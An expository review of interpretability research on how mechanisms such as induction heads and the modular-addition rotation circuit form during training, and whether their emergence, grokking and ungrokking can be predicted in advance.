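In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also arise when several features merely cover different parts of a range, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. With only three random groups, this comparison is weak, since all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as candidate groups. Steering did not clearly separate the candidate groups from the random ones either. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and seven of the eight candidate groups that qualified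 for the steering test scored in or below that range. The eighth scored 0.42 and had also passed the prediction test. It seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Shai and colleagues say they predicted the belief-state geometry before finding it, but there is no dated record of the prediction. They derived the shape from the known rules that generate the data, without using the network's activations, but they chose where in the network to look only after the final layer had failed to show it. The obvious alternative explanation, that the network stores only next-token predictions, fits the results nearly as well on Mess3 but clearly worse on the three-bit process. Most of the tests come from Simplex, the group behind the 2024 paper, or from people working with it, including Levinson, who had its funding and computing resources.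 The main exception is Jerpelea, at Columbia University. The follow-ups have varied the data, the type of network and the method, and the results become less clear as the data come closer to ordinary language.

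## Induction heads and grokking measured during training

Researchers seldom know the rules behind a network's training data, so most explanations start from the finished network. They can test such an explanation on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, by measuring when each part of the mechanism appeared. Two well-known studies did this, one with language models that learn to repeat earlier text and the other with a tiny network that learns to add. In both, a mechanism formed during or before an abrupt change in behaviour. Showing that anyone could have used the mechanism to predict the change is harder, and most attempts to do so date from 2025 and 2026.

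### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story contains the words "Mrs Dursley smiled" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, two attention heads in different layers make "Dursley" more likely to come next:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the one after it. The list of numbers at "Dursley" then records both the word itself and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
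2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with what every earlier position records about its predecessor. The position of "Dursley" matches and gets a high score.
3. The head copies "Dursley" from that position to the current one, which raises its probability as the next token.

A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this because the score between two positions depends only on the lists at those positions, and the list at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it until some head has moved that information there.

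Anthropic researchers described this circuit in 2021, in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so they expected it to work on nonsense. They gave the model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions. The mechanism also implies that the weights that determine where an induction head attends should favour matches between identical tokens, and that those that determine its output should favour the token it attends to. Both were true of all the induction heads in the model. The researchers found no induction heads in one-layer models. They wrote that large models form many of them, and that they seemed to be central to in-context learning, which is using earlier tokens to predict later ones better, but they left the evidence for that to their next paper.

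### A sudden change in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The team scored in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A positive score means that the model predicts better when it has more preceding text.

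Early in training, the score was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there in both small and large models. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Before the rise, the ratio was less than 1.2.

The team also scored every head for prefix matching. They showed the model a random sequence twice and measured how much each head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current token the first time. Heads with high scores appeared abruptly in the same window, where the training loss also had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never acquired much in-context learning.

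Predictions of individual words also fit the account. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better during the window at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A copying mechanism explains why "Potter" became harder to predict there, while a general improvement in prediction would not. Olsson and colleagues present the passage only as an anecdote, and they chose it after they knew about induction heads.

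"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence from timing as medium in strength and correlational for models of every size. Its main concern is a common cause. If a network learns to combine the work of heads in different layers at that point in training, induction heads would appear along with any other mechanism that needs two layers, and those other mechanisms might provide much of the in-context learning. A constant in-context learning score after induction heads form also doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same. Models get better at predicting the 50th token as training continues, so keeping the loss on the 500th token 0.4 nats lower may take additional mechanisms.

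The timing is also less exact for large models. The team had 200 checkpoints of each small model, about one for every 50 million tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, taken at step numbers that doubled each time. One fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so two changes a billion tokens apart could have looked simultaneous. The team also trained each of the 34 models only once, and models with the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so they don't count as 34 independent trials.

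One-layer models do not show the change, as the mechanism implies. Olsson and colleagues considered this weak evidence because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so they ran interventions, including the smeared-key experiment.

The 2021 paper stated the general claim, but its remark about large models suggests that the team had already seen some of the evidence, so the claim was hardly a forecast. The team had worked out the mechanism from the weights of a small finished model, without using the training curves of the other models. The main rival explanation, a common cause, would produce the same coincidence in time. Many of the same people carried out both studies, but the second used a new method and mostly new, much larger models. Other researchers have since seen induction heads form abruptly in their own models and in public ones, which confirms the sudden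 change but not its role in in-context learning.

### Addition by rotation

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The networks got every training example right but failed on new ones, as though they had memorised the answers. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly got the new ones right too.

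Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the induction-head study, wanted to know what happens inside such a network in the meantime. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where numbers return to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The team used weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights, so a weight stays large only if it helps reduce the loss. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

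Nanda worked out from the trained weights that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and a number $b$ by those of $\beta = w_k b$. It combines the two with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. The network did this at five key frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

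For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each unit is a rotation by 14/113 of a full turn. With complete turns removed, 70 becomes 76/113 of a turn and 60 becomes 49/113. These add up to 125/113, which is the same direction as 12/113, the angle for 17. Because complete turns don't change the direction, the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

The network scores each candidate answer $c$ using $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 if $c$ is correct. One frequency is not enough to identify the correct answer reliably. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 because it is eight units from the correct answer, 17, and eight units make almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

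Cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so that remainder was apparently left over from memorisation.

### Three phases, seen from the end

Nanda and colleagues then turned these ablations into progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly during training before an abrupt change in behaviour. They split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only a constant and the waves for $a+b$ at the five key frequencies remain. It is low if the rotation algorithm works well on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed and everything else remains. It should be low for a network that has memorised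 its examples, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, and high for one that relies on rotation.

On these measures, training fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
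| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the rotation algorithm while its accuracy hardly changed. Test loss dropped only once weight decay began to remove what remained of the memorised solution, which had been causing wrong answers to new sums.

Excluded loss changed thousands of epochs before test loss did, so it anticipated grokking in one sense, but no one could have computed it at epoch 5,000 because the team found the five key frequencies it depends on in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the typical approach, in which researchers derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

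The team also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. This measure requires knowing that frequencies matter, but not which ones the network will use. It rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. Even a measure that changes early can't be used to predict when the transition will happen unless someone knows what value it must reach. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such threshold and could not predict the timing in advance.

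Later work suggests that the frequencies may sometimes be predictable before training. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler networks with two layers and no attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies and ends with one. They proved that the remaining frequency is the one that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. In principle, someone could therefore predict a neuron's final frequency from its random starting weights. However, this analysis mainly concerns networks trained on every possible sum, which do not grok. The 512 neurons in their main example also ended up covering all 11 available frequencies, so there was no short list of key frequencies to predict. When they held back some of the sums, they found that memorisation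 perturbs the competition between frequencies.

Excluded loss tested a rival account of grokking, though it did not forecast anything. Some researchers had suggested that a network groks because it moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. If so, there should be no steady progress beforehand. The team had derived the algorithm from the network at the end of training, so measurements from the middle of training were new evidence, and they counted against the random-walk account.

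Nanda and colleagues recorded no prediction in advance. They worked out the algorithm without using the early checkpoints, but took the frequencies used to measure those checkpoints from the finished network. The random-walk account predicted something other than the smooth progress they found. An account in which the network gradually builds the algorithm by some route other than rotation would also have predicted smooth progress, but it would not explain why these five frequencies matter. The same team ran the tests and reported broadly similar phases with other random starts, network sizes and moduli. A separate group at Yale, He and colleagues, also describes memorisation followed by generalisation under weight decay, but divides the generalisation into two stages.

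### Dating induction heads before training

One way to avoid hindsight is to use only what engineers know before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried this with two settings, batch size $B$ and context size $C$. The batch size is the number of passages that the network processes before each update of its weights, and the context size is their length in tokens. They trained small GPT-2 models with different settings, recorded when the prefix-matching score began to climb, and fitted a formula for the number of updates this takes:

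$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before induction heads form. With batches of 512 passages, it gives only about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference, which fits the earlier finding that models of very different sizes form induction heads at about the same point in training.

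The correlation between calculated and observed times was 0.986, across settings that ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Aoyama and colleagues had estimated the constants from observed times, so this figure is better evidence of how well the formula fits than of how well it would forecast a new kind of run. The models from 2022 provide a rough check. They processed about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula gives 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw the change in their small models at about 1 to 3 billion. The passages were longer than most of those used to fit the formula. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion tokens in these models.

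A longer context does not always help. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context delays induction heads in a controlled task. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) fits power laws in which the time a related type of attention takes to emerge depends on sequence length divided by the number of repetitions in the context. Aoyama and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by separating three effects. A longer passage of ordinary text provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of words, which both speed up learning, but it also contains more distractors, which slow learning down. In an artificial retrieval task, the effect of the distractors can outweigh the other two.

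The formula does not use how an induction head works, so its success would not confirm the mechanism. Another of the team's experiments is more relevant. Copying helps prediction only if a repeated word tends to be followed by the same word as before. The team generated text that varied how often words repeated and how reliably the same word followed, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same word followed 90% of the time. They did not form when 90% were repeats and the same word followed 10% of the time, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. In the second text, always predicting the same word as before would be wrong 90% of the time.

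### Using one head to forecast another

A formula based on settings predicts that induction heads will form at the same point in every run with those settings, even though the timing varies with the random starting weights. The mechanism could be used to forecast each run separately. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the previous-token head should appear first and might give advance warning of the induction head.

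Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the score of a previous-token head could predict when a model learns to copy repeated sequences. The 30 two-layer transformers in the test differed only in their random seeds, and they learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Copying emerged a median of 975 steps after the best previous-token head reached a score of 0.10, and the runs reached the two points in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.977). Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and copying emerged within the window in all 15 of the other runs. A window of the same width at a fixed step would have contained only about one run in six if the runs were evenly spread.

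Howe then published the exact rule in a code repository before training new models. The rule succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It also raised no false alarms in six new runs where induction could not develop.

This doesn't yet show that the previous-token head matters because it is part of the circuit. If some runs learn faster than others, anything that grows during training will appear earlier in the faster runs. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe therefore built an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without copying. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the previous-token head appeared anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm every time. This is consistent with the head being necessary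 but not sufficient for induction, and it makes the head alone an unreliable alarm. A combined rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms.

The fixed delay also failed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found that the warning came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to copying, with a median of 84%. A new rule predicted copying at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning, and it was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate. This test was easier than the earlier ones because Howe had chosen the limits to cover the whole range of the 80 runs. For a warning at step 5,000, they allow a window of 1,250 steps. The five results fell in a much narrower range, between 1.16 and 1.23.

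The expected order also appears in public models that Howe did not train. In an early checkpoint of OLMo-2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a previous-token head had formed but the model could not yet copy. In Pythia, a family of models released with many checkpoints, previous-token heads were well developed at 1.07 billion tokens while the induction score was still 0.02. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, it had risen to 0.93. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints made the jump in this interval. They share the same batch and context size, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula correctly predicts that they jump at the same point, but its estimate of about 0.8 billion tokens is somewhat early.

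Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used such public checkpoints to forecast induction from the same precursor. Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, froze them, and then predicted when induction would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Different choices of threshold and interpolation gave errors between 4% and 13%, while forecasts from randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%, no better than guessing. This suggests that the precursor helps predict timing. The result is less precise than it sounds, because the checkpoints are far apart and the dates are interpolated between them. Any held-out Pythia model would also be a fairly easy case, because the family changes in unison.

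Howe's forecasts have a dated public record, but Howe controlled the repository and scored the forecasts. None of the numbers in the rule came from the blind runs. Differences in speed between runs could explain much of the correlation, but not the failure in the language designed to produce false alarms. Dong tested the same precursor separately, with other models and another statistical method. So far the results cover one capability, and Howe's models had only two layers.

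### Forecasting grokking

Most attempts to forecast grokking have looked for signals that require no knowledge of the circuit. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures the shape of the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies as the weights change. In one experiment, networks learned to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 runs grokked, and in 11 of those the measure rose beforehand. The length of the warning, $\Delta t$, fitted a power law in the time to grokking:

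$$\Delta t = 0.149\, t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

The fit is very close on a logarithmic scale ($R^2 = 0.99$), but it is of little use for predicting when grokking will happen. In the fastest runs, the signal came at around step 800 and grokking at around step 1,700. In the slowest, the signal came at only about step 3,000 and grokking at around step 115,000. A small error in locating the signal could therefore shift the forecast by tens of thousands of steps. For the slowest runs, the formula predicts a warning time of 140,000 steps, which is longer than the total time to grokking.

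*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses spectral entropy to forecast when grokking will happen. This entropy is high when a matrix spreads its strength over many directions and low when a few dominate. Each run's forecasts came from a curve fitted only to the other runs. On average, the forecast error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before grokking, which is roughly half the training budget. The curve explained only about half of the variation in the time remaining before grokking. Someone watching a run also could not tell when its forecast had become accurate, because checking this requires knowing when grokking happens.

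Howe's grokking results are a reason for caution about all such signals. One spectral measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but then failed a test with criteria fixed in advance. It had largely been detecting which runs Howe had interfered with. Thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic did not work on image recognition, and those fitted on image recognition did not work on modular arithmetic. For the arithmetic networks, no rule kept false alarms to 5%, because some runs that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful runs did shortly before they grokked. The same caution applies to excluded loss. A partly built solution may look like a sign of coming grokking when researchers already know that the run succeeded, but it can also appear in runs that fail.

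The exact timing of grokking can be predicted in simpler settings. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives formulas for when grokking occurs and how long the plateau lasts in a simplified statistical model of learning. The calculated times matched those observed in its experiments whenever the model reached the target accuracy. The formulas provide the kind of advance threshold that Nanda and colleagues lacked, but only for systems simple enough to analyse mathematically. The transformer that adds by rotation is the best-understood case of grokking, but the account of its circuit still doesn't predict when grokking will occur.

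## Training experiments with the outcome predicted in advance

Researchers who understand a mechanism can change the network or its training data in a way that should make the mechanism form sooner, or break down after it has formed, and then train again to test the prediction. This gives stronger evidence of cause than a coincidence in timing, because a change aimed at one mechanism should mostly leave other possible causes unchanged. In the two best-known experiments of this kind, Anthropic researchers redesigned language models to make induction heads easier to form, and a Google DeepMind team removed training data from networks that could already add.

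### Smeared keys

An attention head computes its relevance scores from queries and keys, which are lists of numbers. The current token provides a query, each earlier token provides a key, and a closer match gives a higher score. An induction head needs the key at "Dursley" to reflect the "Mrs" before it, but in an ordinary one-layer model each key depends only on its own token.

Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the previous one:

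$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the key that head $h$ computes for position $j$. Training adjusts $\alpha^h$ along with the other weights, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. The head is ordinary if the fraction is 1, and every token has the key of the token before it if the fraction is 0. A query that matches "Mrs" then gives its highest score to "Dursley", one position later. Only the keys change, so the head still copies "Dursley", and a single head does what normally takes two.

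If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack. Deeper models might show it earlier, since they no longer need to form a previous-token head first. If induction heads are only one of several important sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first two predictions, with in-context learning forming in one-layer models and forming earlier in deeper ones. The timing of induction heads shifted with it.

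This helps with the common-cause problem, because smeared keys would not have produced the improvement in a one-layer model if it came from a general ability to combine heads in different layers. Smeared keys don't isolate induction completely, though, because they help with any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. For example, a head could use one to respond to "New York" as a unit. The prediction for deeper models was also hedged with a "perhaps", so unchanged timing there would not have refuted the account.

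Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, meaning that a transformer that forms them gains most of the improvement. A large model may also have other mechanisms and come to rely on them later in training. They rated the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where smeared keys made less difference.

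### What one layer cannot do

The experiment assumed that an ordinary single layer is not enough for induction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version of this. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision can always give the right answer only if

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

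for some constant $c$. Its size must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The proof uses the network to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She must send at least $k$ bits to be sure of answering him. Suppose her bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. Together they can write the sequence 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, in which every second token is one of Alice's bits and Bob has put one question mark before the bit he wants and another at the end. A network that does induction will match the final question mark to the earlier one and output the 0 that followed it, which is the bit Bob wants.

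In one layer, each of Alice's bits contributes to a head's output through a key that depends only on that bit and its position, so Alice can add up her contributions without knowing where Bob put his question mark. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average of $m$ numbers and one total, which takes about $mp$ bits, and he works out the rest. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, she would have sent him too little information to recover an arbitrary bit, which is a contradiction. With smeared keys, the only step that fails is Alice computing the total alone, because the key at each of her bits would depend partly on Bob's token before it.

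The theorem does not explain why the one-layer models of 2022 failed to learn induction. By the theorem's measure, a model with 8 heads, 512 dimensions and 16 bits of precision has a size of about 65,000, and the 2022 study tested in-context learning on passages of only 512 tokens. Unless the constant is large, the theorem does not rule out that such a model could perform induction. It also does not address whether training would find the necessary weights. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were harder to train on the task than two-layer ones, and these experiments are closer to the original claim.

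### Holding parts of the circuit in place

Smeared keys give a network one part of the induction circuit from the start. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied each part in turn. They fixed some activations throughout training at the values a finished component would produce, a method they call clamping, and let the rest of the network learn.

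The two-layer networks saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label another image of one of the two characters. Since the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, the networks could succeed only by looking back at the earlier images and labels. They first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

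When the team gave a first-layer head perfect attention to the previous token from the start, the change was still abrupt, with much the same shape. When they supplied everything the first layer does, learning took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000 but was still abrupt. It became smooth only when one part was left to learn. The team identified three parts: passing each token's content to the next position, matching the current token against it, and copying the answer to the output. Each is of little use until the others work, so progress on any one of them barely lowers the loss at first. This fits Howe's later finding that previous-token heads can develop in networks that never learn induction.

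The result for copying was surprising because researchers had generally considered copying easy. It also helped to explain why induction heads formed later when the team increased the number of characters or labels. More characters slowed only the learning of matching, and more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way. That would be a novel prediction, but their experiments used small networks and at most a modest number of labels, and they interpreted the delays after measuring them.

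Olsson and colleagues published the smeared-key prediction together with its result, so there is no dated record that the prediction came first. They had already worked out the mechanism from ordinary models, without relying on this result. A rival account, that layers combine in some general way, predicts no improvement in one-layer models, but an account based on other uses of neighbouring tokens could predict one. The same team made and tested the prediction. Other researchers have since tested parts of the mechanism in quite different models and with different methods, including a proof and clamping.

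### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

The account of grokking in the previous section describes how one network adds, but not why training should replace memorised answers that already fit the training data perfectly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general reason and used it to predict effects that nobody had reported.

They assume that a network contains two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. Both get every training example right. The network can still lower its loss by raising the score of each correct answer, which makes it more confident, but higher scores require larger weights. Weight decay penalises these, so training minimises

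$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay and $P$ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm. Suppose that memorising takes a norm of 30 to reach some level of confidence, and generalising takes 20. The penalties are $450\alpha$ and $200\alpha$, so training can lower the total loss by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

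For grokking, the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn. The team checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, where training could change only the strength of each table. The delayed improvement seen in grokking appeared when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When the team made it less efficient, test performance never improved, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

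The amount of training data enters because each new example gives a memorising circuit something more to store. A generalising circuit already gets the new example right, so its cost stays the same. If there are only a handful of examples, memorising them should be cheaper than building an algorithm. Somewhere in between is a critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$, at which the two circuits are equally efficient:

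$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

Four predictions follow from this picture, though with different degrees of force:

1. As the dataset grows, memorising should require a larger norm for the same scores, while generalising should not.
2. If a network that generalises continues training on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples, memorising becomes the cheaper option, and the network should return to it. The team call this ungrokking. Its final test accuracy should drop sharply when the reduced dataset falls below the critical size.
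3. The final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. In the example above, doubling $\alpha$ doubles both penalties and leaves their order unchanged.
4. Near $D_{\text{crit}}$, a network may settle on a mixture of both circuits and get only some of the test examples right. This is semi-grokking.

The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. Suppose that multiplying all the weights of a circuit by $c$ multiplies its scores by $c^\kappa$. The penalty for a score $s$ is then proportional to $s^{2/\kappa}$. If $\kappa = 1$, one circuit that provides a score of 10 has a penalty of 100, while two equally efficient circuits that provide 5 each have a total penalty of 50, so a mixture is better. If $\kappa = 4$, the penalties are about 3.2 for one circuit and 4.5 for two, so the network should use only one of them. The dividing line is $\kappa = 2$, and the theory doesn't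 determine which side a given transformer is on.

### What happened when the data shrank

The tests used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113, as in the earlier work on grokking. To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorisers by training networks on sums with random answers. For generalisers, they used large datasets and checked that over 95% of the strength of the output scores came from the rotation algorithm. Memorising more answers took a larger parameter norm for a given score, while the norm for generalising stayed flat. Results varied widely with the random starting weights. The comparison also assumes that a network memorises real sums much as it memorises random answers, which the experiment does not establish.

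In the ungrokking experiment, networks trained first on all 12,769 sums and then on only a small subset. Final accuracy on the other sums fell from very high to nearly zero as the subset became smaller, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly. In repeats on nine other algebra tasks, accuracy usually fell at a subset size that did not depend on weight decay.

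Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old material as it learns something new, because the team only removed training examples, and the network already answered all the remaining ones correctly. Vikrant Varma said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that ordinary forgetting would suggest a gradual loss of accuracy, while the theory predicts an abrupt one. Without the theory, it would be even harder to predict that final accuracy doesn't depend on weight decay, because weight decay drives the change. Varma recalled that weaker weight decay made ungrokking slower, as expected, but the paper doesn't include that result.

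The change does not always look sharp. In an appendix, Varma and colleagues plot accuracy for networks with similar parameter norms and describe its dependence on dataset size as smooth. Some networks also stopped at intermediate accuracy. More seriously, the same appendix reports that networks that started from a general solution reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. The starting point would not matter if the critical size depended only on the efficiency of two circuits. The team call $D_{\text{crit}}$ an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. The theory also predicts only that a critical size exists, so experimenters have to measure its value.

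Semi-grokking was harder to produce because training takes extremely long on small datasets and the critical size varies from run to run. The team trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, hoping that chance would balance the two circuits in some of them. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one, with 1,532 sums, accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

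These temporary plateaus make the six cases less convincing. The theory describes where training ends, but Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have reached full accuracy with more time. They suggest that training keeps finding more efficient generalising circuits, which is plausible but was not part of the prediction. A lack of semi-grokking would not have refuted the theory, so these results should raise our confidence in it less than the ungrokking results do.

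The word "circuit" is also less specific here than in the study of modular addition. The theory treats the two circuits as separate and adds their outputs. Varma told AXRP that this is "completely unrealistic", since the circuits share many weights, and that the team did not have a good picture of how a network implements them. The predictions therefore come from the efficiency of two types of solution. They would be the same if the network added by some method other than rotation, provided that method's efficiency behaved in the same way.

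### Repeats by other groups

Huang, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University found semi-grokking in their own networks, as they report in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers of seven widths on between 2,000 and 4,000 sums, with 11 random starts for each combination. Wider networks needed fewer sums to reach nearly perfect accuracy, with 3,000 enough at a width of 64 and 4,000 at a width of 32. Below those sizes, average accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 sums. An intermediate average could also result from some networks succeeding completely while others failed, but the team also show a single run whose accuracy stopped partway.

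They use "ungrokking" differently, for a network that is trained from scratch on too little data, memorises it and never generalises. This supports the existence of a data threshold, but other theories had already predicted one. The more distinctive prediction is that a network will lose a general solution it has already learned, and no other group appears to have published a replication of the experiment that tested this.

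Huang and colleagues extended the theory to networks too small to memorise all their data. They reasoned that if wider networks can memorise more but need fewer examples to generalise, then at some dataset sizes performance should rise with width, fall, and rise again. Researchers had known about this pattern, called double descent, for years, but the extended theory indicates when it should occur. As predicted, it became more pronounced when the team used less data or made the task harder to generalise by asking for the square of the sum.

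Other tests concern the requirement that generalising be slower to learn than memorising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that networks well above the size needed to memorise their data still generalise immediately. It predicts the size at which grokking begins by comparing how long a network takes to memorise random data with how long it takes to generalise. This fits the efficiency theory's simulation, in which generalisation was delayed only when memorising was faster. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) finds a threshold in how much of the data very small networks must see, and likens it to the critical dataset size. It also warns that claims about grokking based on a single random start can mislead.

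### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of the efficiency theory is that it relies entirely on weight decay to explain grokking, yet networks can grok without weight decay. The first paper on grokking reported such cases, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites two-layer networks that grok on modular arithmetic without any regularisation (a penalty on complexity). Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They speculate that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also tends to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking becomes slower but doesn't disappear as weight decay gets weaker. In Lakatos's terms, their proposal is so far an adjustment to the theory's auxiliary assumptions, and it needs a new prediction of its own.

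AXRP's interviewer proposed an obvious prediction, which Varma accepted. If some pressure other than weight decay favours efficient circuits, networks that grok without weight decay should also ungrok when they continue training on too little data. Varma added that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary if efficiency means something other than a small norm. That qualification would make a failed prediction easier to explain away.

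*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) has since reported that networks trained without weight decay stopped generalising after about ten million steps on the original dataset, with no examples removed. The efficiency theory does not predict this, because a generalising circuit that is more efficient at one point in training should still be more efficient later if the data stay the same. The result doesn't refute the theory where weight decay is present, but it shows that a network can lose a general solution without crossing the critical dataset size.

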